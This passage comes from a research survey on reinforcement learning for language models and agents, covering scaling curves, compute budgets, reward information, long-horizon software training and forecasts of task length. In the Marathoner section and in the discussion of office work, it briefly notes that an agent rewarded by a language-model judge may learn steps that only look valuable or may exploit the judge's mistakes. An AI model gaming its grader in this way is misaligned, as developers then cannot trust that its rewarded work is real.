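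However, reversing one choice at a time in the finished recipe hardly moved the ceiling and mainly affected speed. The components evidently make up for each other to some extent. It is also unclear whether a few of them mainly affect the ceiling or speed. The paper's summary lists the data curriculum, which drops problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time, among the choices that mainly affect speed, but the curriculum raised the ceiling in the paper's own test.

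The ceiling applies only to one model, one set of training problems and test problems of the same kind. The smooth curves describe only runs that remained stable. A recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran past the length limit.

### Later scaling studies

A developer midway through a run may not be able to tell whether a ceiling is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The paper notes that Meta reported such a line for its Muse Spark model. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 updates, fitted both curves, and then continued training to 350 updates, which took nearly twice the compute.

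The straight line and the S-curve were often almost identical over the first 200 updates, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. After they separated, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one that also trained on programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning tests. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to test problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier case.

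A developer must also decide how to divide the compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat the budget as the product of problems per update, attempts per problem and number of updates. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts remained best at large budgets, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. On problems with success rates of at most 6%, the best number levelled off earlier.

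Extra attempts made the model more reliable on the easier problems and uncovered rare correct answers to the harder ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 512 attempts contains a correct answer 99% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of 16. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem made little difference, but they varied it only from 8 to 32 and used fewer problems as it rose to keep the total attempts per update constant.

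These experiments all started from an already pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied pretraining, which was feasible because they used chess and small models. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. The researchers trained them first on human games, then on synthetic examples of reasoning about moves, and finally on puzzles that gave a reward only if every move was right.

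The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the higher it scored on puzzles after a given amount of reward training. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reward training. When a model had little pretraining, extra reward training did not make up for it. From these relationships, Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of compute for reward training, measured by success at the first attempt, rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. For solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

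A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same two relationships between pretraining and reward training, but the researchers didn't estimate the best split for it. The results support the view that a good prior policy reduces how much reward training a model needs. The percentages come from chess and may not hold for language models.

Such regularities need not exist in every environment. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) successfully extrapolated results in two games, but irregularities in one game led them to argue against scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

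### What developers have spent

Reward training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Their longest run used the same number of GPU-hours on newer chips.

Three technical reports from smaller projects give further figures. Those in *EngGPT2* (2026) include all of the model's pretraining. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describe existing models adapted to Indian languages and Cantonese, respectively, so their figures leave out the original pretraining.

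| Model | Reward training, GPU-hours | Other training, GPU-hours | Reward training relative to other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | About 2.7 million (implied by the 3.75%) | 3.75% |
| EngGPT2 | At most 4,000 (includes fine-tuning) | 235,000 | At most 1.7% |
| Indic model | 763 | About 52,000, without the original pretraining | 1.5% |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | 1,697 | 327, without the original pretraining | 519% |

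The last two percentages mostly reflect how much other training the developers did, and can't be compared with the first two. Published budgets may also omit a lot of compute. The Cantonese total rises to 2,472 GPU-hours with failed attempts included, and the Indic figure excludes tests, retries and discarded runs.

How much compute reward training takes also depends on whether one counts GPU-hours or operations. EngGPT2's training after pretraining took 1.6% of all GPU-hours but only 0.6% of all operations, because the hardware ran at less than 10% of its capacity. A model writes answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. In the main stage of Cantonese reward training, writing answers took 81% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. Answers from the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. Checking answers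 took very little time, about 11 seconds over 150 updates in an earlier stage, though it would take longer with a slow environment.

These shares may be far too low for the largest developers. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased reward-training compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

### How much information a reward carries

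In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reward training is inherently inefficient because a reward contains so little information. Information theory measures the information in an outcome of probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. Ord estimates that a token of text carries at most about 16 bits early in pretraining, falling to about 3 as the model gets better at predicting text.

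A pass-or-fail reward carries, on average,

*p* × log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

bits, where *p* is the success rate. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At a success rate of 1%, the average is only 0.08 bits, because the model almost always fails and the reward is rarely a surprise. The same is true at 99%, which matters to developers who want to make a fairly reliable model more reliable.

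In pretraining, every token of text provides information. In reward training, the model must write a whole attempt to receive one reward.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token | Compared with 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times less |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 times less |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.000001 | 3 million times less |
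| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.00000008 | 37 million times less |

Ord considers attempts of 10,000 tokens typical of reasoning models from the time of o1. He roughly guesses a million tokens for tasks that took people about an hour and a half, which o3 could complete in half of its attempts. If longer tasks need proportionally longer attempts, the information per token keeps falling as tasks get longer.

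The calculation gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a reward, and Ord himself warns that this limit may matter less than it seems. One reason is that some bits are more useful than others. Those from the reward are about whether the model did what its developers wanted, while many of those in internet text are about the exact wording of hasty comments. For example, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a model for 200 updates with 512 problems each and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers. If each reward was a simple pass or fail, the model received at most 1.6 million bits, as much as pretraining provides in about 550,000 tokens, or roughly four or five novels. Yet the run clearly improved the model's mathematics, which nobody would expect from pretraining on a few more novels.

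A good prior policy also reduces the number of bits a model needs. In the ten-stage lock with 100,000 buttons per stage, identifying the right combination takes 166 bits without prior knowledge, but only 10 bits if the prior policy gives each right button a probability of 0.5. The agent still needs about a thousand attempts, because each one provides only about 0.01 bits. Reward training of language models may be similar, since *Sparse but Critical* found that replacing a few percent of a base model's tokens was enough to match a trained model.

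Partial credit can raise the limit. Grading a program on 20 unit tests can provide up to 20 bits, but usually provides fewer because tests tend to pass or fail together. Training KataGo to predict who owns each point on the Go board provides up to 361 labels per game. Ord accepts that partial credit could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) says that rewards for intermediate steps provide a more frequent signal, but that a learned grader requires additional compute.

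Comparing reward training with pretraining per token leaves out how much GPU time each token takes. In pretraining, a GPU can process all the tokens of a text at once, whereas in reward training the model must generate its answers one token at a time. The low hardware utilization in *EngGPT2* suggests that reward training is at an even greater disadvantage per GPU-hour than per token.

Ord argues that reward training succeeds despite these numbers because it teaches narrow skills very well, though it produces less general ability than pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found some support for this. Reward training on mathematics reliably improved mathematics, but other abilities improved or declined depending on the model. But they also trained models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions, which provide information at every token, and a Gemma model trained this way got worse at everything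 they tested outside mathematics. Narrow training data can therefore produce narrow skills even when it provides plenty of information.

### Reward training compared with longer thinking

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses charts that OpenAI published to estimate the returns to reward training. The accuracy of o1 on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times as much compute to think before answering, but only from about 33% to 66% when it received 100 times as much reward training. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the second slope is about half the first, so Ord concludes that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reward training. A later chart for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reward training.

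By this rule, ten times as much reward training helps about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Ord compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. He assumes that each such step helps as much as letting the model think 1,000 times as long. Matching one step would then take a million times as much reward training.

Ord's million-fold figure depends heavily on how much search a given increase in training is worth. One of his two sources for the 1,000-fold assumption is Jones's work on Hex, where ten times as much training was worth about 15 times as much search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would be worth only about 225 times as much search, and Ord's estimate would fall from a million to about 50,000. The rate also varies between systems. All the training in Hex was reinforcement learning, but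 the same tenfold increase in reinforcement learning replaced only three times as much thinking in o1.

Comparisons between models are also confounded. OpenAI may have changed the base model, the training data and the algorithm between o1, o3 and GPT-5, so we can't attribute all the differences to the amount of reward training. Ord observes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit a further tenfold increase in reward training. But he has no figure for GPT-5's reward training, so this isn't independent evidence. Confounding is less of a problem for the original o1 charts.

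A slope measured on one model may not apply to the next. Shen and colleagues found steeper slopes after more pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by changing the numerical precision. ScaleRL's fitted curve rises from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with about four times as much compute, then flattens, so a slope from one part of the curve is little help in predicting results far beyond it.

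The benefits of reward training are also hard to separate from those of longer thinking. Ord compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and its reasoning successor, Sonnet 3.7. Reward training gave a modest improvement at the same answer length, and most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long. But the model could use that length well only because of the training. Developers can also train a later model on the best long answers, so that it needs less thinking to solve the same problems. This replaces some of the compute used each time the model runs with compute used once, in training.

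Outsiders can't determine how large these effects are, because developers keep most of their training curves confidential. OpenAI's original o1 charts didn't show absolute amounts of compute. Ord infers from the similar quality of other companies' models that none of them gets much better returns, but two companies could reach similar quality with very different mixes of pretraining and reward training.

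Ord's argument about cost is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the exact slope. If reward training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute, an increase of 9%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 2, and a third to 11, which is 5.5 times as much as before. An xAI chart suggests that by July 2025 Grok 4 used equal compute for reward training and pretraining. Ord, writing that November, thought other leading companies were close behind and expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive. His argument assumes that training methods stay roughly the same. In Stratego, better algorithms and a faster simulator produced a stronger player that was several hundred times cheaper to train, and a saving of that size would postpone Ord's limit considerably.

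## From single answers to agents: tools, screens and long tasks

A language model that answers a mathematics question only adds tokens to a text. An agent also writes tokens, but some of them form tool calls, which are requests that a program carries out. In a terminal, a tool call may run a test or delete a folder. On a desktop, it may click at a certain position. The program then returns an observation, such as the command's output or a new screenshot, and the agent continues from there.

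The model still picks from the same vocabulary at each step. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million positions to click, but the model can write a position as two short numbers. A button of 100 by 40 pixels covers 4,000 positions, so even random clicks would hit it about once in 500 tries.

The environment changes much more. The agent can't undo everything it does, and the result of a command may depend on things it can't see, such as which version of a program is installed. An attempt can take hours. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, so each attempt must start from the same state. That is easy with a folder of code, which a computer can copy, but much harder with a live website that other people are using.

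### One software task, from set-up to update

In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to work on software for hours at a time. They built 100,000 tasks from changes programmers made to 10,000 projects on GitHub. In one task, the agent must reorganise part of LightLLM, a program for running language models, so that the code for two outside libraries sits in separate modules.

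For each task, the system copies the project as it was just before the programmers made their change. It puts the copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment with four processors and 10 GB of memory. The agent has to install whatever else the project needs. Its instructions usually come from the programmers' description of the change. The tests that the programmers added check the new functions, and the project's older tests check that everything else still works.

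The model makes eight separate attempts. The time limit is 5 hours for a change of 100 to 200 lines and 20 hours for one of more than 1,000 lines. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails one test out of fifty gets the same reward as one that doesn't run.

Zhang and colleagues add a bonus of 0.5 if a second language model judges that the later half of the attempt contains an exceptionally valuable step, such as finding and fixing a hidden bug. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass, and one of these and one failed attempt earn the bonus. The rewards are then 1.5, 1, 0.5 and five zeros, and GRPO gives the attempts advantages of 2.06, 1.15, 0.23 and −0.69. The update therefore makes the actions in the failed attempt that earned the bonus more likely. The bonus is useful when all eight attempts fail, because it can still separate better failures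 from worse ones, but it could also train the agent to produce steps that only look valuable to the judge. With a bonus of 0.8, the score on the FrontierSWE benchmark fell from 26.4 to 24.1. The researchers suspect that the larger bonus left the agent with too little incentive to pass the tests, though FrontierSWE has only 17 problems, so the difference could be chance.

Each update uses 256 attempts across 32 tasks. Credit assignment is as crude as it is for single answers, but the attempts are far longer. The trained agent averaged 648 tool calls and 3.6 hours per problem on FrontierSWE. The system also updates the model while attempts are still running, so a long attempt may come from an outdated policy. This problem also slowed OpenAI Five's learning.

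Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 of the tasks in three different harnesses, and Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the 40,820 attempts that passed every test.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 10.2 | 18.2 | 26.4 |
| NL2Repo | 17.9 | 23.8 | 34.7 |
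| SWE-Marathon | 0 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 27.3 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 43.8 | 58.4 | 77.5 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning contributed about equally overall, but the final agent was still far behind its teacher on the hardest benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 79.8 on FrontierSWE and 35.9 on SWE-Marathon.

### How many tasks, and how hard

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of tasks used for reinforcement learning from 1,000 to 8,000. They report steady improvement on FrontierSWE and Terminal Bench 2.0, but show the intermediate scores only in a chart. The whole reinforcement learning stage added 8.2 and 7.5 points on these benchmarks, so the effect of going from 1,000 to 8,000 tasks is probably smaller. Some of the effect may come from longer training, since one pass through 8,000 tasks takes 250 updates, compared with 31 for 1,000 tasks.

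Of the 8,000 tasks, 3,000 were chains of five unrelated tasks, with a limit of 40 hours. If an agent completes each part half the time, it completes the whole chain only 3% of the time, and a group of eight attempts includes at least one success 22% of the time. Chains of five gave better results than shorter or longer ones. Chains train an agent to keep working, but they don't require it to carry a plan from one part to the next, as a single 40-hour project would.

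In a simpler environment, the benefit of extra training tasks levelled off much earlier. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on TravelPlanner, where an agent plans trips by searching a local database with six tools. A plan succeeds only if it obeys common-sense rules and meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget. Raising the number of training tasks from 100 to 1,000 increased a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 37.5% to 49.9%. Another 1,000 tasks added only 0.9 percentage points.

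The two results are compatible. All the travel requests use the same tools and database, so 1,000 of them may cover most of what there is to learn, whereas software projects differ widely. In Procgen, too, the number of levels an agent needed depended on how much the levels varied.

The mix of easy, medium and hard requests affected the success rate more than adding a second thousand requests did. Training on 1,000 hard requests, which combine several requirements, gave a success rate of 25.9%, probably because the model rarely produced a good plan. Easy requests alone gave 45.3%, and a mixture of 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard gave 49.9%.

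Wu and colleagues also compared GRPO with ARPO, which explores more by starting extra branches where the model is uncertain. ARPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.1% to 37.5%, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.8% to 58.3%. This fits the view that a better prior policy reduces the need for special exploration methods, although the evidence comes from only three small models.

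### Harder, easier and faulty environments

An environment can become much harder while the goal stays the same. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task of matching customer, bank and invoice records. In the original version, the agent can read three files directly. A language model then rewrites the environment so that the agent must first look up links and prepare an export. The next version keeps these steps and adds an archive and a damaged index that the agent has to rebuild. An automatic check confirms that the records can still be recovered.

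The model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved the original task with three tool calls. In the final version, it made 171 calls and was still collecting records when it reached the limit of 50 turns, each of which can contain several calls. Across three benchmarks with 294 tasks, all six models tested did worse in the harder environments. On Claw-Eval-Live, a benchmark of office-style workflows, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 82.9% to 5.7% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 86.7% to 28.6%.

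Some of this drop reflects the turn limit, and a model given more turns might have finished. The comparison is also unfair to DeepSeek, because the procedure stopped making an environment harder once DeepSeek had failed it three times. But a test on 15 tasks makes it fairly clear that the added dependencies between steps caused the failures. DeepSeek completed none of the tasks in the harder environments and all of them after the researchers removed those dependencies.

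Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, instead made environments temporarily easier. For the first 100 training updates, the environment sometimes suggested a useful next action, such as entering the laboratory to look for materials. For the next 100, it sometimes gave the model extra information, such as how much of the task was complete. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and BFCL, a test of tool use in conversations. They then tested the models without this help.

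The hints improved scores over ordinary training by an average of 2.82 percentage points. This is a small effect, and each score is the best of about 40 tests during a run, which adds noise to the comparison. With hints, one model's score fell from 41% to 34% on requests with missing information, where it should have asked the user a question. Hints can raise a low success rate, but on AppWorld, a harder environment of simulated apps, the models never earned a reward even with these hints.

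Faults in the environment can also weaken the reward signal. In the travel study, Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random during training and tested the models with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but a rate of 10% clearly lowered the success rate. The recorded attempts used for imitation averaged 9.2 tool calls. With that many calls, a failure rate of 5% would cause at least one fault in 38% of attempts, and a rate of 10% would do so in 62%. With 648 calls, a failure rate of only 0.1% would affect 48% of attempts. An agent can often retry a failed call, so a fault doesn't necessarily ruin an attempt, but longer tasks evidently need more reliable environments.

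### Whether the gains reach new environments

An agent trained in one environment may have learned skills that apply elsewhere, or just habits that work only there. The 2026 studies provide limited evidence on which it learned.

| Study | Training | Test | Gains in environments not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Changes to GitHub projects | Five coding and terminal benchmarks | Yes, but only within software and terminal work |
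| Wu and colleagues | Travel planning | Seven question-answering benchmarks with a Wikipedia search tool | Mixed, depending on the model and the reward |
| Jing and colleagues | Recorded attempts in harder environments | Original versions of three benchmarks of computer work | Yes, but from imitation without reinforcement learning |
| Agents-A1 Team | Search, engineering, science, instruction following and tool use | Benchmarks in the same domains | Not tested outside these domains |
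| Yuan and colleagues | SciWorld and BFCL | Other tasks from SciWorld and BFCL | Not tested |

The travel study is the most informative about transfer to a different kind of task. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.1% on the question-answering benchmarks at the start and 41.9% after imitating successful travel plans. After reinforcement learning, it averaged between 36.7% and 42.9%, depending on the reward. The reward with the most partial credit led to the best travel plans but the worst question answering. Nearly all of this model's transfer came from imitation, perhaps because that stage taught it how to use tools at all. In smaller models, reinforcement learning added up to 4.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and up to 14.1 for the smallest.

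Jing and colleagues compared two sets of 8,428 recorded attempts by DeepSeek, one from ordinary environments and one from harder versions of them. Three Qwen models did better on all three benchmarks, by 7.0 to 14.6 points, when trained on the recordings from the harder environments. The researchers found no overlap between the training and test tasks. However, the recordings from the harder environments may be longer, which could account for some of the gain.

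Training on several domains at once can cause conflicts. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (Agents-A1 Team, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that was first trained to imitate about 100,000 recordings, averaging 45,000 tokens each. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 61.0 to 74.6, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 47.4 to 41.6. The team attributes this to some tasks needing one long stretch of reasoning and others needing short reasoning between tool calls.

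The team then trained a separate teacher for each domain, some of them by reinforcement learning. The general model made its own attempts, and the teacher for the relevant domain supplied better probabilities for each token. This brought the score on Humanity's Last Exam back to 47.6 and kept the gain on BrowseComp. The result is evidence that one model can have the skills of several specialists, but each of those domains had its own training data.

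### What attempts and environments cost

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly guesses that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute. He assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

Short attempts by small models are much cheaper. In the travel study, the 7-billion-parameter model made 40,000 attempts (1,000 requests, eight attempts each, five passes), and training took 368 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, training cost about 74 cents per request, or 2 cents per attempt.

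For the longest tasks, Greenblatt's estimate may be too low. A sandbox at an assumed $0.20 an hour would cost $0.71 for a 3.6-hour attempt, not counting the model's compute. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 run cost about $340 per game, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $34,000. That figure overstates a developer's cost, because customer prices include a profit margin and a developer may need far fewer than 100 attempts. Zhang and colleagues used eight per task in each group. The cost per task can differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on the model, the length of the attempt and how often the model succeeds.

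Time is a separate constraint. One pass through the 8,000 *Marathoner* tasks takes 64,000 attempts. If each lasted 3.6 hours, they would add up to 26 years of sandbox time. Even with 1,000 sandboxes in parallel, the pass would take more than nine days.

Developers also have to build the environments, and Greenblatt argues that they could reasonably spend about as much on building one as on the compute to train in it. A budget of $1 billion would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, which is about the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time. Developers can spread the cost further by producing many similar environments at once and reusing them in later training runs.

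Automatic methods can take far less work, at least when they start from an existing environment. In Jing and colleagues' study, each accepted change to an environment took a language model 89,000 tokens and less than two minutes on average. These figures exclude abandoned versions, the tests with DeepSeek and the work of the people who built the original benchmarks.

Checking tasks can take more work than building them. Kimi K3 made about 159,000 attempts to produce the 40,820 successful ones, nearly four attempts per success, and some took hours. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the task was too hard or its tests were broken. Kimi K3 had not attempted the 8,000 tasks used for reinforcement learning, so its successes don't show that those tasks can be solved.

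### Why software is ahead of office work

Progress in software doesn't translate directly to other computer work. METR found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that models' task time horizons for operating websites and desktops through screenshots were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at a similar rate. The ratio may have changed since then, and the benchmarks differ in more than their domain.

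Newer scores are hard to compare. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks, a June 2026 result counts only fully completed tasks (20.6%), while later scores include partial credit. The difference can be large. In the travel study, the 7-billion-parameter model after imitation passed 77% of the common-sense checks and 41% of the checks on users' requirements, but only 19.7% of its plans passed every check. A rise from 20% to 60% on OSWorld 2.0 could therefore come entirely from the change in scoring.

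The size of the interface may make desktop work harder, but it is probably not the main reason. In the travel environment, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded, even with only six tools to choose from. Jing and colleagues made tasks far harder by adding steps that depend on one another, without changing the goal. Finding the right button in a picture can still be difficult, but that is a problem of perception.

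Missing training data is a more plausible reason. The internet has a lot of code, commands and error messages, but few records of where people clicked and what was on their screens. OpenAI had to pay people to record their inputs while playing Minecraft before it could use online videos of the game. If data is the main obstacle, recordings of people or stronger agents at work should narrow the gap quickly.

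Weak rewards are another obstacle. Software projects often come with tests, but there is no equivalent test for whether a presentation is good or an email is tactful. A developer can use a language model to judge the result, as Zhang and colleagues did for their bonus, but the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Partial credit can help where full success is rare. The Agents-A1 Team trained its tool-use teacher on only 64 tasks that the model had narrowly failed, and ranked failed attempts by the share of requirements they met. In the team's own tests, imitation and this training together raised the average score on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, from 32.5 to 82.5. But the starting model's official score is 81.2, so the real improvement could be from 1 to 50 points.

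An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents the same office tasks through commands and through a screen, with equal amounts of training data and the same automatic checks. If the gap disappeared, data or rewards would be the likely cause. None of the five training studies made this comparison.

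## What the evidence implies for forecasts of agentic capability

To turn these results into dates, a forecaster has to estimate how much training a long task takes and how quickly developers can supply it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the best-known attempt, estimates when developers could afford to train AI that transforms the economy.

### Biological anchors

Cotra starts from the human brain to estimate how many parameters such a system would need. A scaling law gives the number of training samples for a network of that size, and she multiplies this number by an "effective horizon length". This is roughly how long a system has to act before there is feedback on whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. The horizon is one token for a model that predicts text, but may be months for a system that runs a company.

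The forecast depends heavily on the multiplier. Cotra considered values spanning nine orders of magnitude, roughly the ratio of 30 years to one second. Moving from one second to one hour multiplies the data requirement by 3,600. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, developers would need three more years to make up for that increase, or almost eight to make up for the full range. The size of the multiplier is probably the most important disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, according to one commenter on *The scale problem in AI*, a forum essay about what agents can learn from short training episodes.

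Experiments by Hilton and colleagues support parts of Cotra's model, including its power laws and the large differences in training between environments. But in their MNIST test, the data requirement grew less than proportionally with the reward horizon. The test also involved no exploration, and the need to explore could push the data requirement for a real task far above Cotra's estimate.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that a task's effective horizon changes during training, depending on the delay between a reward and the actions the agent is currently learning. An agent may first master skills with quick feedback, such as hitting a target, and only later those with slow feedback, such as choosing which part of the map to defend. The amount of training needed for early progress would then be a poor guide to the amount needed for the last skills.

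Parameter count is also a flawed basis for comparing networks with the brain, because some networks use each parameter many times per decision while others use only a small part of their parameters. Hilton and colleagues suggest comparing operations per decision instead. They also found that, outside the MNIST test, the best network for a given compute budget was smaller in reinforcement learning than in models that predict data, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Training a brain-sized network by reinforcement learning alone would therefore take more compute than training one to predict data.

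Language models avoid much of the extra training that delayed feedback requires because they learn mostly by predicting tokens, where feedback is immediate. Long delays occur only in the reinforcement learning that follows, so a long effective horizon multiplies a much smaller amount of training.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

In 2019, forecasters disagreed about whether AlphaStar's success in StarCraft II was progress towards general AI. Sceptics pointed to mistakes that no good human player would make. In one game, an intermediate version of AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its own buildings. It could have lifted a building out of the way, but it destroyed one instead and began rebuilding it before the units had left. The sceptics concluded that AlphaStar had learned what to do in familiar situations without understanding cause and effect.

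François Chollet argued that a system can solve a problem by recognising patterns if its training data cover the problem densely enough, and that a victory in StarCraft or Dota therefore shows only that the developers trained on enough data.

Others replied that causal reasoning is one more kind of computation, which training can find if the network is large enough. They noted that AlphaStar had not used explicit planning, even though its game seemed to require it. They were unsure how large the network would have to be and whether it could learn mostly by imitation, which mattered because reinforcement learning was so expensive. One participant guessed that competing with a human would take between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters.

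Later developments favour the second side, particularly on imitation. The systems that became general-purpose agents first learned from human text. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, although practice on similar games may have helped. But Chollet's objection still matters for forecasts, because a high score in one environment is weak evidence of performance in another unless the forecaster knows how much the two have in common.

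After DeepMind's XLand results in 2021, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested in *Proposal* directly measuring how far reinforcement learning success transfers to larger action spaces and more complex environments. They wanted to train agents with the same algorithm while varying the size of the world, the number of actions, the range of goals and the number of players. They argued that extrapolating from XLand without such measurements would be like predicting GPT-3's performance from a model that had seen only the vocabulary of basic English.

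They also give a rough reason to expect the number of actions to matter less than the variety of situations. If A is the number of actions, S the number of states and G the number of goals, an agent without randomness or memory has

A^(S × G)

possible policies. With 10 of each, that makes 10^100. Doubling the number of actions raises it to about 10^130, while doubling the number of states raises it to 10^200. Meulemans and colleagues expect these numbers to greatly overstate the difficulty, since a network can treat similar situations alike.

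### From compute to task length

Nobody knows the true law, but a simple calculation shows what different laws would imply. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods get three times as much out of each unit. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumes nearly the same rate when he equates a fourfold gain in effective compute with about half a year of progress, which implies growth of about 16-fold a year.

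Suppose also that the training a task requires grows as its length to the power *k*. The maximum task length that developers can train for then grows by a factor of 15^(1/*k*) a year, which is 15 for *k* = 1, 3.9 for *k* = 2 and 2.5 for *k* = 3.

If a task ten times as long takes the same number of attempts, each ten times as long, *k* is 1. If it also takes ten times as many attempts, *k* is 2. The tabular formula SAH³/ε² gives *k* = 2 when the number of states stays the same and the agent must reach a fixed percentage of the maximum return. Because ε then grows in proportion to H, the agent needs a number of episodes proportional to H, each with H decisions.

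These numbers can be compared with the growth in METR's task time horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with METR's older estimate of seven months.

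| Doubling time | Growth per year | *k*, if effective compute grows 15-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 0.95 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.3 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.3 |

The choice of period alone therefore moves *k* from about 1 to more than 2. The growth of effective compute is also uncertain. OpenAI increased reward-training compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If tenfold growth a year were typical, the four-month doubling time would imply a *k* of 1.6. Efficiency can also improve much faster than threefold a year. The cost of training a top Stratego player fell by a factor of 400 to 600 in three years, or about eightfold a year.

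Even exact inputs wouldn't identify *k*, because METR measures task length in human working time, not the number of decisions in a training episode. Models may also complete longer tasks because of better pretraining, longer reasoning or a better harness.

The value of *k* matters for forecasts because it changes how much future growth the same past growth implies. Suppose that compute has grown fivefold a year and task length eightfold. If *k* is 1, effective compute has grown eightfold a year, so better methods contributed a factor of 1.6. If *k* is 2, effective compute has grown 64-fold a year, and better methods contributed a factor of 12.8. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, task length would double every 18 months in the first case and every 6.5 months in the second.

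The required training might not follow a power law. With random exploration it can grow exponentially, as in the ten-stage lock. If each additional hour of task length multiplied the required training by ten, a 15-fold annual increase in effective compute would add only 1.2 hours a year, however long the tasks already were. METR's values have instead grown by a large factor each year, which is evidence against such a steep rise in required training for the tasks it measures.

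### What METR's trend can date

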